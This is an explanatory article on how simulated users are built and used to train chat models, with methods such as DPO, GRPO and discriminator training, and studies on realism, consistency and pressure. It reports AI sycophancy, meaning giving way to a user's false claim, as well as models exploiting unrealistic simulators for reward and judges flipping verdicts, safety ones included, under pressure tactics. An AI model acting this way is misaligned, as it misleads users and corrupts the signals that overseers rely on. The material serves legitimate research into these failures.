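# Simulated users in the training of chat models: how varied and adversarial partners shape what a model learns to handle

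## How simulated conversations are used to train a chat model

A chat model is a large language model that answers people in conversation. Its developers first train it to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text, and then train it further on example conversations so that it replies as an assistant. This second stage requires many conversations, some of which involve no human. In these, one language model writes the user's side and another writes the assistant's, and the developers train the assistant model on the result.

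The model being trained is the *target*. The model that plays the user is the *partner*, or simulated user. It works from a *partner profile*, which describes the user's goal, attitude, knowledge and style, and the pressure to apply. *Pressure* is anything a partner does to get the target to abandon a sound answer or its character, such as insisting, flattering, getting angry or citing an authority.

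In the 2000s, before chat models existed, researchers used simulated users called agenda-based simulators to train spoken dialogue systems, such as telephone services for finding a restaurant. Each simulator had a goal, such as finding a cheap Italian restaurant near the station and getting its phone number, and a stack of things still to say. After each of the system's turns, the simulator took items off the stack or added new ones.

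### A disputed answer

In one invented example, the profile describes a home cook who has lived at 2,500 metres for twenty years, dislikes correction and appeals to experience when challenged. The partner, playing the cook, asks whether pasta needs more or less time there than at sea level. The target correctly answers that it needs more, because water boils at a lower temperature at altitude. The partner replies that this is nonsense because water boils quicker in the mountains, and that anyone who lives there knows it.

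The objection is awkward because it is partly true. The pot does boil sooner, since water at that height boils at about 92 °C. Suppose the target now produces two candidate replies. Reply A apologises and agrees that pasta cooks faster. Reply B agrees that the pot boils sooner, then explains that the pasta needs a few more minutes because the boiling water is cooler. Reply A shows *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. The developer wants more replies like B, and there are three common ways to get them.

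### Copying the better reply

The simplest is supervised fine-tuning. The developer puts reply B into the transcript and trains the target to reproduce it token by token. The transcript also holds the cook's messages, though, and a target trained on every token would learn to write those too, including the claim that the chemistry is nonsense. So developers usually compute the loss, the quantity that training drives down, on the target's tokens only:

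$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{k} m_k \,\log \pi_\theta(w_k \mid w_{<k})$$

Here $w_k$ is the $k$-th token of the transcript, $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the target with parameters $\theta$ assigns to it given the preceding tokens, and the mask $m_k$ is 1 for the target's tokens and 0 for all others. *Thinking with Programming Vision* (2025) gives essentially this formula for dialogues with tools, and masks the tools' output along with the user's words. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) describes implementing the mask by setting the label of every system and user position to −100, a value that the loss ignores. The cook's messages remain in the context, so the target's reply still depends on them. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts instead of learning to respond to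 them.

A mask of this kind selects tokens by speaker, regardless of quality. If the target had sent reply A and corrected itself two turns later, loss on all of its turns would train the collapse as well as the recovery. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two versions of one model. The first is trained with loss on every assistant turn. The second, which reasons before it answers, is trained with loss only on the final assistant turn, but its developers cut each conversation off at different assistant turns to get up to five training examples from it. Under either scheme, the model can learn to imitate a bad middle turn unless someone filters it out.

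Training a model on the user's messages instead of the assistant's produces a simulated user. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, using WildChat, a corpus of real conversations with chatbots.

### Preferring one reply to another

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, which does not use reply A, preference training uses both replies. In its older form, developers collect many pairs and fit a reward model, which gives each reply a score $r$ such that B is preferred to A with probability $\sigma(r_B - r_A)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. They then use reinforcement learning to train the target model to produce high-scoring replies while staying close to its starting behavior.

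Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the reward model. The constrained problem has a known best solution: take the starting model, multiply the probability of each reply by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for $r$ expresses the reward through the probabilities of the two models, plus a term that depends only on the conversation so far. That term is the same for A and B, so it cancels when one subtracts their rewards. The result is direct preference optimization, or DPO:

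$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid H)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid H)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid H)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid H)}\right)\right]$$

$H$ is the conversation up to and including the cook's objection, $y_w$ is the better reply (B), and $y_l$ is the worse one (A). The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is usually a copy of the target frozen before this training, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the target close to that copy. Training makes B more probable relative to A, with the change in each measured against the frozen copy.

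At the start of training, the target and its copy are identical, so both ratios are 1 and the loss for this pair is $-\log 0.5$, about 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of B by 3 and lowers that of A by 5, with $\beta$ at 0.1, the bracket becomes 0.8 and the loss falls to about 0.37. The pair's weight in the gradient also falls, from 0.5 to about 0.31, because the method weights each pair by how wrongly the target still ranks it. Rafailov's group reports that a naive version without this weighting can make the language model degenerate.

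Simulated users can also help to decide which reply counts as the better one. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, trained an assistant for document editing, coding and mathematics. At each turn they sampled several replies and let a simulated user carry the conversation on from each, for at most two further turns. They then ranked the replies by how those continuations came out. A high-ranked reply became the chosen one and a low-ranked reply the rejected one. The chosen reply and the simulated user's answer to it joined the transcript, and the process started again from there. A reply that looks helpful in isolation can lose under this scheme. In one of their coding examples, a full program built on guesses about the request scored well below a reply that first asked what the user needed. (In character training, which aims to give the assistant stable values and manners, the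 better reply must also show the right traits.)

### The next turn depends on the last reply

Both methods so far take everything before the reply as given, so a large file of prompts, each ending with a message from an angry cook, would supply the same $H$ without a live partner.

The user's next message depends on the model's reply. After reply A, the cook says thanks and leaves with a false belief. After reply B, he might ask for the boiling point, lose his temper, or concede. A transcript recorded with another model contains only one such continuation, in which the cook is responding to something the model being trained did not write.

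Write $x_t$ for the user's $t$-th message, $y_t$ for the target's reply to it, and $H_t$ for the conversation up to and including $x_t$. The user then enters the mathematics as a probability distribution over the next message:

$$x_{t+1} \sim p(x_{t+1} \mid H_t,\, y_t)$$

Reinforcement learning has a name for this object. The conversation so far is the state, the target's reply is the action, and the *transition function* gives the probability of each next state. Since the target's own words are already fixed, the only uncertain part of the next state is what the user writes, and so the user is the transition function. For a simulated user the distribution also depends on the profile $c$, and the probability of a whole conversation $\tau$ with $n$ exchanges splits into factors:

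$$P(\tau \mid c) = p(x_1 \mid c)\,\prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid H_t)\,\prod_{t=1}^{n-1} p(x_{t+1} \mid c, H_t, y_t)$$

The target controls the middle factors, and the partner controls the others. Changing the partner therefore changes which conversations the target takes part in, even if the opening question stays the same.

Training data are *on-policy* when the current target wrote the replies in them, and *off-policy* when another model, or a much earlier version of the target, did. *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) explains why this matters for long conversations. Methods such as DPO, applied to a recorded dialogue, commonly treat all earlier turns as one long prompt and train only the last reply. The target therefore learns to finish conversations that another model conducted. In use, it has to continue from its own earlier replies, which may be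 worse or simply different, so low error in training may not carry over. This mismatch is called *covariate shift*. For example, a target trained on transcripts in which a stronger model explained boiling points clearly at the first attempt gets no practice helping a cook confused by the target's own muddled explanation.

Gao and colleagues' solution was to generate new conversation histories in each round of training. The current target and a simulated user talk up to a randomly chosen turn, where the target produces two replies, and the conversation then continues to the end from each one. Training fits the relative probability of the two replies to the difference between the final scores, and the next round starts from the updated target. They report that an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed a 70-billion-parameter model on long dialogues. The 70-billion model also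 played the user throughout, so the result holds for conversations with that partner but is little evidence of how the models would compare with others.

COLLABLLM allows a rougher comparison. Wu's team first trained a model by DPO on prepared transcripts in which GPT-4o played the assistant, then trained it further on data from its own simulated conversations (on-policy data). With this further training, a judge's rating of interactivity rose from 82 to 92 in document editing and from 50 to 60 in mathematics, but accuracy in mathematics rose only from 15.5% to 16.5%. The second version also received more training overall, so the comparison cannot isolate the benefit of on-policy data.

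DPO can train on replies from its own reference model or from another model. The standard recipe samples the pairs of replies from the reference model, but in practice developers like to reuse public preference data. When the model that wrote those replies is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first train the reference model on the preferred replies, which narrows the mismatch between the two models.

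### Scoring whole conversations

The third use drops the prepared reply altogether. The developer lets the partner and the current target talk, which produces a *rollout*, and a *judge*, usually another language model, scores it. Training adjusts the target to raise the expected score

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim P(\cdot \mid c)}\left[R(c,\tau)\right]$$

where $R$ is the score. Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *MIMESIS*, use an objective of this form and keep the partner frozen while the target learns.

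Their work and that of Suh and colleagues both use an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). Suppose four rollouts begin with the cook's question and the judge scores them 8, 7, 3 and 2. The mean is 5 and the standard deviation about 2.5, so the normalised scores are roughly 1.2, 0.8, −0.8 and −1.2. The update makes the target's tokens in the first two rollouts more probable and those in the last two less probable, with a limit on the size of each step. The target can therefore learn to give replies like B without anyone writing one for it, as long as it produces similar replies often enough for the judge to reward them.

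The loss here also omits the partner's tokens. Taking the logarithm of $P(\tau \mid c)$ turns the product in the factorisation above into a sum, and the partner's terms contribute nothing to the gradient because they do not contain $\theta$.

In the experiment by Suh and colleagues, each simulated conversation ran for at most five exchanges, as do 91% of the conversations in WildChat. Two judge models each scored the conversation with a whole number from 0 to 10, and the reward was the average. The judges could see a summary of the user's goal that was hidden from the model being trained, so they could reward the model for working out what the user wanted.

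When a whole conversation gets a single score, training pushes every reply in the same direction, even if the target flatters the cook in its second reply and explains itself well in its fourth. Phan and colleagues tried to make this signal more precise by using something only a simulated user can supply, a private thought written before each message. After the rollout, another model turns that thought and the message into a short coaching note on the target's reply. Training then gives more weight to the tokens that would have been more probable if the target had seen the note. Across nine simulated users that were not used in training, the mean score rose from 29.54 to 31.09.

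### Why developers simulate the user

People could do all of this, but it would be expensive. In the user study that tested COLLABLLM, Wu and colleagues paid 10 dollars per conversation, and conversations averaged 28.4 minutes. Their prepared training data contain 7,457 turns. They report settings of at least two candidate replies per turn and three simulated continuations per reply, which imply roughly 45,000 short continuations. This was a modest academic project, and it used the data only for the offline half of its training.

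Scale is one reason to use simulated users. The training methods also need to return to the same point in a conversation and try a different reply. This is easy with a language model, which can be given the same partial conversation again, but hardly possible with a person who has already read the first reply. Simulation also avoids exposing real users to a half-trained model. Suh's group counts this among the reasons to simulate, and *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) likewise treats improving an assistant before real users talk to it as a critical use of simulators.

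The saving makes training depend on how realistic the partner is. *User Simulators Bridge RL with Real-World Interaction* (Lin and Tomlin, 2025) points out that reinforcement learning searches for whatever earns a high score, so it pushes the model to exploit any unrealistic feature of the simulated user. In the paper's example, a tutor practises on a simulated student that already knows the subject and accepts any explanation, so the tutor earns its reward without learning to explain. The cook could fail in the same way. If the partner gives in whenever the target repeats itself firmly, the target can earn high scores by repeating itself, without giving a good explanation about cooler water.

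## What the simulated user is made from

Whether the cook gives in to firm repetition depends largely on the model that plays him. A developer can use an ordinary chat assistant, a model trained on messages from real users, or a *base model*, which has learned to predict text but has had no training as an assistant. Further training can make the imitation more convincing or more consistent.

### An assistant told to play a user

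The easiest simulated user to build is an assistant model instructed to act as a user, called a *role-play simulator*. The developer writes the user's profile into the prompt, so they need no user data and can change the user from a cook to a nervous teenager by editing a sentence. Suh and colleagues note that projects that train assistants in simulation have consistently relied on role-play simulators, even as more realistic simulators have appeared.

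The instructions have to work against the model's earlier training, which rewarded complete and helpful answers. Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, give an example from a travel-planning task in which the user had a private list of ten preferences. The travel assistant opened by asking how the user was doing. The human participant said they were all right. The role-play simulator said it was doing well, was in town for the day, and wanted COVID-friendly places with outdoor seating. Depending on the model, role-play simulators stated an average of 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people. Part of that gap comes from the measurement, because these simulators tend to copy the wording of their list and the model that counted preferences detected copied wording more easily.

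*User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction* describes the same fault in a simulated patient, who recites every symptom in the prompt. Real patients forget some symptoms or withhold them. In another example, a simulated buyer accepts the first reasonable espresso machine it is offered. Telling the buyer to be persistent only makes it stubborn, because it still has no reason to care about cleaning the machine every week.

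The most direct comparison with people comes from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), which gave 451 people and 31 simulators the same customer-service tasks. The simulators were too cooperative, wrote in a uniform style and showed little realistic frustration or ambiguity. AI agents succeeded more often with the simulators than with people.

Role-play simulators also often fail to end a conversation when a real user would. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, told several of them to produce an end marker once the user's goal was met, then compared where they stopped with where real users had. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement, GPT-4o scored 1.4 and the best role-play simulator scored 15.3.

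Chat models playing users can even slip into the assistant's role. In another of the group's tests, the user asks a multiple-choice question, and the assistant replies that it is unsure and asks the user for the answer. Someone who wanted to know the answer could not supply it, but GPT-4o stayed in the user's role only 39% of the time.

Better instructions did little to make assistant models write like human users. Naous's team told the simulators to spread information over several turns, keep messages short and make occasional typing errors. A detector of AI-written text still gave GPT-4o's messages an average 3% chance of being human-written, compared with 90% for messages from real users.

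### Why a better assistant can be a worse user

Naous and colleagues conclude that "better assistants yield worse simulators". They reason that the two roles call for opposite habits. A user sets the direction, leaves things out and sticks to their original goal, while an assistant fills the gaps and follows the user's lead. Training that strengthens the assistant's habits should therefore weaken the user's.

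Their results support the more modest claim that a stronger assistant is not reliably a better simulated user, and is much worse on some measures. GPT-4o stayed in role far less often than the smaller GPT-4o-mini (39% against 80%), was easier to distract from its goal and was worse at ending conversations. But its first messages were more varied, it copied less of the stated goal, and its writing scored as slightly more human on the detector. The larger of the two Llama assistants likewise won on three of the six measures and lost on three, although the paper's text reports only one of those wins.

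### Training on what real users write

Naous's team built UserLM-8b, an 8-billion-parameter user simulator, by fine-tuning a model on the users' messages in WildChat. They started with 478,498 English conversations, removed near-duplicates and used 343,951 for training. They kept each user's conversations in the same part of the data, so the test set contained only users the model had not seen in training.

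A conversation with $K$ turns gives $K+1$ training examples. In the first $K$, the model learns to write the user's next message from everything before it. In the last, it learns to end the conversation with a special token after the assistant's final reply.

Each example also includes a statement of what the user wants, which GPT-4o wrote after reading the whole conversation. A developer cannot steer the simulator towards a task without this statement, but if it is fully detailed, the simulator just repeats it. The team therefore used a general summary. For the cook, this might be "the user wants to know how altitude affects cooking", which leaves the simulator to bring up the pasta and the twenty years in the mountains.

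The team measured how well the model predicts real users by its *perplexity*, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the real text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. On PRISM, a collection of conversations from a different source, UserLM-8b scored 7.4, while the best model without this training scored 20.8.

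At both sizes tested, a simulator that started as a base model predicted users better than one that started as an assistant. Among those that started as assistants, the 8-billion-parameter model did worse than the 1-billion one (27.3 against 18.5, where lower is better). This is some of the better evidence that assistant training makes a model worse at predicting users, though the two models came from different Llama releases and so differ in more than size.

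Six further tests looked at behaviour. The table includes USP-8b, an earlier simulator whose developers had fine-tuned it on about 95,000 conversations.

| Test | GPT-4o playing a user | USP-8b | UserLM-8b | Real users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variety of first messages | 74.4 | 94.4 | 94.6 | 94.0 |
| Wording shared with the stated goal (lower is better) | 7.7 | 6.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| Ending at the right point | 1.4 | 21.3 | 63.5 | – |
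| Rated human by the detector | 3.3 | 77.7 | 80.2 | 90.2 |
| Staying in the user's role | 38.9 | 98.1 | 94.0 | – |
| Keeping to the goal when the assistant suggests something else | 71.0 | 97.6 | 94.7 | – |

Both fine-tuned simulators do well, and USP-8b is slightly ahead on role and goal. UserLM-8b's clearest advantage is stopping at the right time.

The team then had GPT-4o, as the assistant, solve 65 coding and mathematics tasks with different simulated users. It scored 74.6% when GPT-4o also played the user and 57.4% when UserLM-8b did. The team treats the lower figure as the more realistic estimate, but no people did these tasks for comparison. UserLM-8b also passed on less of the required information (about 76%, against 85% for GPT-4o) and was much more likely to add demands of its own, such as a particular name for a function. Real users also leave out information and add demands,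 but how often they do so on these tasks is unknown, so the experiment shows that UserLM-8b is harder to work with than GPT-4o but not whether it is as hard as real users are.

Training UserLM-8b took a modest 227 hours on four graphics processors. The larger drawbacks are that a developer needs a great many real conversations and gives up some control. A developer can give the model a goal but can't set its temper or expertise, because it imitates a broad general audience. Naous and colleagues suggest training it further on data from particular groups, such as non-native speakers of English, but such data are hard to collect. They also warn that the model may produce toxic language, since its base model probably had no safety training.

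More data of the same kind would not show what the user had in mind. Lin and Tomlin (2025), in *What does it take to build a human-like user simulator?*, point out that WildChat contains at most a few conversations per person and does not record what anyone believed or knew. Two people may both say they understand a technique from linear algebra and mean very different things. A simulator trained only on their words may learn to imitate the average person who says so. Lin and Tomlin would prefer richer data on fewer people, for example from students who explain their thinking aloud as they solve problems.

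### Base models as a mixture of people

Kang and colleagues propose skipping both assistant training and user data. A base model has read text by a vast number of people, and to predict the next words well it has to pick up what sort of person is writing. They describe its ideal behaviour as a mixture:

$$p(x \mid H) = \int p(x \mid H, z)\, p(z \mid H)\, dz$$

Here $x$ is the user's next message, $H$ is the conversation so far, and $z$ is everything about the writer that the text does not state, such as mood, beliefs and aims. The formula describes choosing a plausible writer given the conversation, then writing what that person would say. Many writers are plausible after one question about pasta, but far fewer are after the complaint about mountain water. Assistant training replaces this range of writers with one steady voice, so the personality no longer depends on the conversation.

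The group compared seven base models with their assistant versions by having each write the next message in real conversations from five collections. On the three collections of open conversation, the larger base models scored between 0.95 and 0.97 on a measure of overlap between two sets of texts, where 1 means they are indistinguishable. The assistants scored well below that. In task-based dialogues, base models had a smaller advantage in reproducing the order in which people give information and make requests, and one assistant slightly beat its base version.

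These tests always supplied a real conversation up to that point, so they provide little evidence about whether a base model can keep up a character for ten turns. In contrary evidence from Naous and colleagues, base Llama models without further training predicted users' messages worse than the assistant versions did. Prompt format is one possible reason for the different results, since Kang's group gave base models a plain dialogue to continue, and a base model depends heavily on the text it is continuing.

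Kang's group acknowledges that base models sometimes drift off topic and lose track of what the user wanted. To fix this, it uses a *tandem model*, in which the base model writes several candidate messages and an assistant model picks one. The assistant can reject candidates but not rewrite them, which keeps its own style out of the messages. This method kept the overlap with human text almost unchanged and best matched the order of people's conversational moves, but it requires generating several messages for every one used.

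Base models do not follow instructions reliably, so a profile needs a different form. *User Simulation via Language Models* (Kang, 2026) describes prompting them with life stories instead of lists of traits. The base model writes these stories itself in answer to open questions such as "Tell me about yourself". A developer can then pick stories whose narrators fit the population of interest. For the cook, the prompt would be a few pages in his own voice about moving to the mountains and learning to cook there. In Kang's studies, base models given such stories reproduced the spread of answers in American opinion surveys better than those given earlier kinds of persona description. This result may not carry over to chatbot conversations, which place different demands on a simulated user.

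### Training the simulator against a detector

Fine-tuning a simulator on real users also makes it settle into the most common ways of saying things. *DIAL* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2025) reports this effect in simulated users of Ash, a mental health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where most of the authors work. In real users' sessions, 87% of word pairs were distinct. The share was 78% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on 40,000 sessions, and it fell to 73% with 160,000 sessions.

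To restore the variety, the team trained a second model, called a *discriminator*, to tell simulated sessions from real ones. It reads a session and gives, after each user message, the probability $p_t$ that the session is real. The message then gets a reward for how far it moved that estimate:

$$r_t = \log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t} - \log\frac{p_{t-1}}{1-p_{t-1}}$$

If a message lowers the probability from 0.6 to 0.3, its reward is about −1.25. In each round, the team found the two messages with the lowest rewards, had the simulator write eight alternatives to them, and paired the best alternative with a rejected one. They kept a pair only if the chosen message made the session look more real and the rejected one made it look less real. They then trained the simulator on this fixed set of pairs with DPO and began the next round with a new discriminator. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the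 simulator could keep exploiting weaknesses in a fixed discriminator.

After three rounds, the share of distinct word pairs was back up to 84%. Team members who saw a real and a simulated session side by side picked out the real one 67% of the time before these rounds and 55% afterwards, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A new discriminator tested against the second-round simulator was more accurate in longer conversations, at 54% after one user message, 67% after five and 76% after ten.

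The team also checked whether the simulator finds the faults that real users run into. They compared how often each of 14 versions of the chatbot gave a flawed reply to simulated and to real users. The correlation was 0.53 with fine-tuning alone, 0.82 after the second round and 0.78 after the third. An ordinary Llama assistant playing the user reached 0.63. With only 14 versions to compare, the differences between these correlations are uncertain. The role-play simulators missed a large share of the faults because their users were too compliant to provoke them.

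This approach needs sensitive data. Ash's users had agreed to research use, software removed names and other identifying details, and a university ethics board approved the study. The transcripts remain private, so outsiders cannot repeat the work on the same data. Zhu and colleagues have not yet used the simulator to train a chatbot, and they warn that others could use such a simulator to make chatbots more engaging at the expense of users' wellbeing.

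Realistic messages do not necessarily make a realistic conversation. In some automated audits, one model plays a user and tries to draw bad behaviour out of another. To improve these audits, researchers gave the auditing model a tool that generated realistic opening messages. The openings then fooled a judge model 47% of the time, up from 23%, but the full audits were no more convincing than before. The judge still recognised them by their harmful scenarios and unnatural escalation. The researchers also briefly tried training a generator against a discriminator with reinforcement learning, but stopped because the training was unstable.

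### Rewarding a consistent character

A simulated user can write like a person but fail to keep a consistent persona. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) describe simulated patients with depression who became cheerful after a few kind words from a simulated therapist. They set out to measure such lapses and then remove them through training.

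They use three measures, each based on a judge model $J$ that returns 1 if two texts are consistent and 0 if they are not. With $c$ for the profile and $x_1, \dots, x_T$ for the user's messages, the first two are

$$C_{\text{prompt-to-line}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} J(c, x_t) \qquad\qquad C_{\text{line-to-line}} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=2}^{T}\, \min_{i<t} J(x_i, x_t)$$

*Prompt-to-line consistency* is the share of messages that fit the profile. If the cook, who dislikes correction, warmly thanks the target for correcting him, that message scores 0. *Line-to-line consistency* compares each message with all the earlier ones and takes the minimum score, so a single contradiction gives it a 0. This catches a cook who mentions his gas stove and later says his stove is electric, even if the profile mentions neither.

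*Q&A consistency* looks for changes of belief that no single sentence gives away. The judge answers $K$ questions about the character from the profile alone, which gives answers $a_k$, and answers them again from the conversation up to each message, which gives $\hat a_{t,k}$:

$$C_{\text{Q\&A}} = \frac{1}{TK}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} J(a_k, \hat a_{t,k})$$

One question might be whether the cook trusts experience more than textbooks. If his later messages suggest that he does not, the score falls.

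The group used prompt-to-line consistency as the reward and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Their main reported result is that this reduces inconsistency by over 55%. The figures for each task measure a different quantity, the increase in the consistency score, which was 58.5% in open-ended conversation, 37.6% for simulated patients and 20.6% for simulated students. The improvement persisted in longer conversations.

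The reward and the main test are the same measure, so improvement on it was to be expected. Human ratings of ten dialogues were consistent with the result, but such ratings are not a very reliable standard here, since pairs of raters agreed only about 73% of the time.

A bigger problem, which Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge, is that the measures behind the reward treat character as fixed and may penalise a justified change of mind. A simulated cook who never accepts the explanation about cooler water would score well, but a target could not learn from him which explanations work. The same is true of a simulated patient who stays equally depressed whatever the therapist does.

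A single score also gives the simulator little information about what went wrong. In *Reinforcing Human Behavior Simulation via Verbal Feedback* (Sun, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the judge also writes comments. The simulator makes a second attempt after reading the comments, and training uses both attempts so that it later does better without comments. On a user-simulation test from Naous and colleagues, this method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score from 0.47 to 0.93, while the same model trained on scores alone reached 0.86. GPT-5.4 scored 0.58, but that comparison is less fair because GPT-5.4 was only prompted, while the smaller model had trained on tasks of this type. In a separate test of social skills, training on scores alone made the model worse at keeping secrets, and adding comments reduced that problem. This matters for any partner whose profile contains information to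 withhold.

### Knowing too much

None of these methods reliably makes a partner ignorant. Lin and Tomlin's simulated student, supposedly a beginner in linear algebra, corrected the teacher's subtle mistakes and then proved a graduate-level theorem. Kang and colleagues say base models have the same difficulty because they were also trained on textbooks. Base models do reproduce many typical human errors, though usually less often than people make them. Kang's group is exploring a supervisor that estimates how likely a person with a given background is to know a fact, and lets the simulator use the fact only that often.

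A smaller model is no substitute for a less informed person, because its mistakes differ from human ones. A language model can also hold a much longer reply in memory than a person can, so a simulated user will not complain of losing track, and training does not push the target model to be brief.

Lin and Tomlin suggest instead controlling what the simulated user can see. In one of their experiments, simulated users began with only a vague description of their preferences and learned how much they liked an option when the assistant proposed it. This imitates someone who remembers wanting a hotel gym only when they see one advertised. A developer could also replace earlier parts of the conversation with a summary, so that the simulated user has to ask for details again. But the developer then has to decide by hand how people remember and change their minds, and may get it wrong.

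### The same profile, different people

However a developer builds the simulated user, its profile leaves most of the person open, and the model fills in the rest as the conversation goes on. *The Illusion of Intervention* (Lin, Yun and colleagues, 2026) shows that the other speaker influences what the model fills in. In its example, a simulated 30-year-old man talks to two health coaches. He becomes a serious athlete when the coach uses technical language, and someone less active when the coach speaks in general terms. If he then prefers the second coach, this may be because the second coach was talking to a man who is easier to please.

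The researchers tested for this *user drift* by asking simulated users control questions about things that a conversation should not change, such as race and citizenship. In one experiment, simulated users of the same age and sex discussed a book with an assistant that either favored or opposed it. Answers to the control questions differed between the two groups, by amounts that varied widely across models. In a similar experiment with films, the two weakest models drifted very little. The researchers suggest that drift comes from skill at inferring who is speaking from context, so better models may be more prone to it.

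This affects training because a developer who compares two versions of the target expects both to face the same users. If a gentler version makes the cook gentler too, that version will score better even if its explanations have not improved.

Lin and colleagues reduced the drift by asking simulated users for more details about themselves and adding the answers to the profile. Region, income, education and marital status sometimes made the drift worse. Details related to the subject of the conversation usually helped, though one model hardly improved. A line on how much chemistry the cook remembers from school would probably help more than a line on his income.

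## How partners are given different attitudes, goals and pressures

A profile involves more decisions than which personal details to include. The developer also chooses what the user wants and whether they admit it, what attitude they take, what they know, how readily they disclose it, what kind of pressure they apply, and how that pressure changes over the conversation. If each of these is a separate setting, the developer can change one and hold the rest fixed. A complete profile for the cook might read:

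> You have lived at 2,500 metres for twenty years and cook every day. You want to know whether to change the time in a pasta recipe written for sea level. Your sister says pasta takes longer in the mountains. You hope to hear that she is wrong, but you don't say so. You are friendly until someone corrects you. You know that water boils sooner where you live, but not that it boils at a lower temperature. You use a pressure cooker, and mention it only if someone asks about your pot. When someone disagrees, appeal to your experience, politely the first time and sharply after that. Accept an explanation that accounts for what you have seen in your own kitchen.

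The last sentence matters as much as the pressure, because a cook with no condition for giving way is merely stubborn.

Suppose the developer changes only the sentence about the pressure cooker, so that the cook mentions it straight away. The cook writes that pasta takes five minutes in his pressure cooker and asks whether the recipe's ten minutes can be right. The target explains that a sealed pot heats water well above 100 °C even at his altitude, while pasta in an open pot would take longer than at sea level. The cook thanks the target and ends the conversation.

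With the original profile, he asks about the recipe but doesn't mention the cooker. The target tells him to add a few minutes because water boils at 92 °C there. He replies that his pasta has been ready in five minutes for twenty years. If the target repeats its explanation of the boiling point, which is correct for open pots but doesn't help him, he responds sharply. If it asks what he cooks in, he tells it, and that explains the five minutes. The one-sentence difference between the profiles means that the target has to practise asking questions rather than explaining.

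Developers write profiles by hand, expand them from large collections of short character descriptions, or search for them automatically. (They can also mine behaviours from real conversations or train the partner by reward.)

### Kinds of pressure

The simplest kind of pressure is a fixed message that a developer can attach to any question. Kondrup, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *StabilityBench*, added such messages, which they call baits, to existing tests of mathematics, health advice and safety. They used four:

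- a wrong answer, which the user suggests after asking the question
- a false statement before the question, such as "Note: the area is 0" ahead of a geometry problem
- the words "Are you sure?" after the question
- a remark that is on topic but doesn't help, such as a fact about coin systems before a problem about coins

Kondrup and colleagues measured the share of questions that a model answered correctly without the bait but incorrectly with it. On health questions, the unhelpful remark produced the highest share, 27.2%. On a test of whether models refuse harmful requests, only the wrong answer and the false statement raised the share above 10%. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7, a setting at which answers vary from run to run, so some of these failures would probably have occurred without any bait. Another problem is that a judge model confirmed only 35% of the altered safety-test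 questions as setting the same task as the originals. The researchers attribute this partly to the judge refusing to deal with harmful text.

*Jagged Judges* (2026), by researchers at Meta, measures that background variation separately. The study tested nine models as judges, which classified texts as safe or unsafe, for example, or as written by a person or a machine. Asking again with trivial changes altered 2% to 9% of verdicts, depending on the model. The researchers then challenged each verdict for ten turns, at six levels:

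1. mild doubt
2. a counterargument
3. an appeal to expert authority
4. an invented consensus, in which three independent reviewers all disagree
5. a random rotation of the first four
6. challenges that another model writes in response to the conversation so far

Levels that look stronger didn't always change more verdicts. In one safety task with a yes-or-no verdict, mild doubt changed 28% of verdicts and a counterargument only 18%. The invented consensus worked fastest, leaving about 73% of verdicts unchanged after one turn, but it had little further effect after the fourth. The adaptive challenger was no more effective than mild doubt at first, leaving about 80% unchanged, but by the tenth turn that had fallen to about 50%. Rotating the tactics was less effective than repeating the invented consensus in 13 of the 14 tasks.

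Different kinds of pressure also changed different verdicts. Judges gave way to counterarguments and to authority on largely the same texts (a rank correlation of 0.69), but the overlap between mild doubt and invented consensus was much smaller (0.36). This suggests that a set of training partners should apply several kinds of pressure, and that some partners should adapt over many turns, since a model that resists a more forceful version of one tactic may still give way to another.

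Where the correct label was known, 56% to 63% of changed verdicts under the first five levels moved away from it, and 70% did under the adaptive challenger. The researchers chose borderline texts, which raised the rates for the first five levels by 5 to 13 percentage points on the one dataset they checked. A judge defending a classification is also in a different position from an assistant talking to a cook, so the overall pattern is a better guide to how an assistant would behave than the exact percentages are.

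### Four kinds of difficult customer

Users can be difficult without disputing anything. In *Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents*, Shim, Song and colleagues (2025) studied models that use software for tasks such as booking a train. They identified four difficult behaviours from marketing research on difficult customers and logs of real chatbot conversations. They left out physical abuse and fraud, as well as toxic content for ethical reasons, so their list covers awkward customers better than malicious ones.

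They built each behaviour by hand, using extra language models to decide when it should occur:

- *Unavailable services.* A model adds three wishes to the user's goal that the software cannot fulfil, such as a window seat when the booking system has no seat selection.
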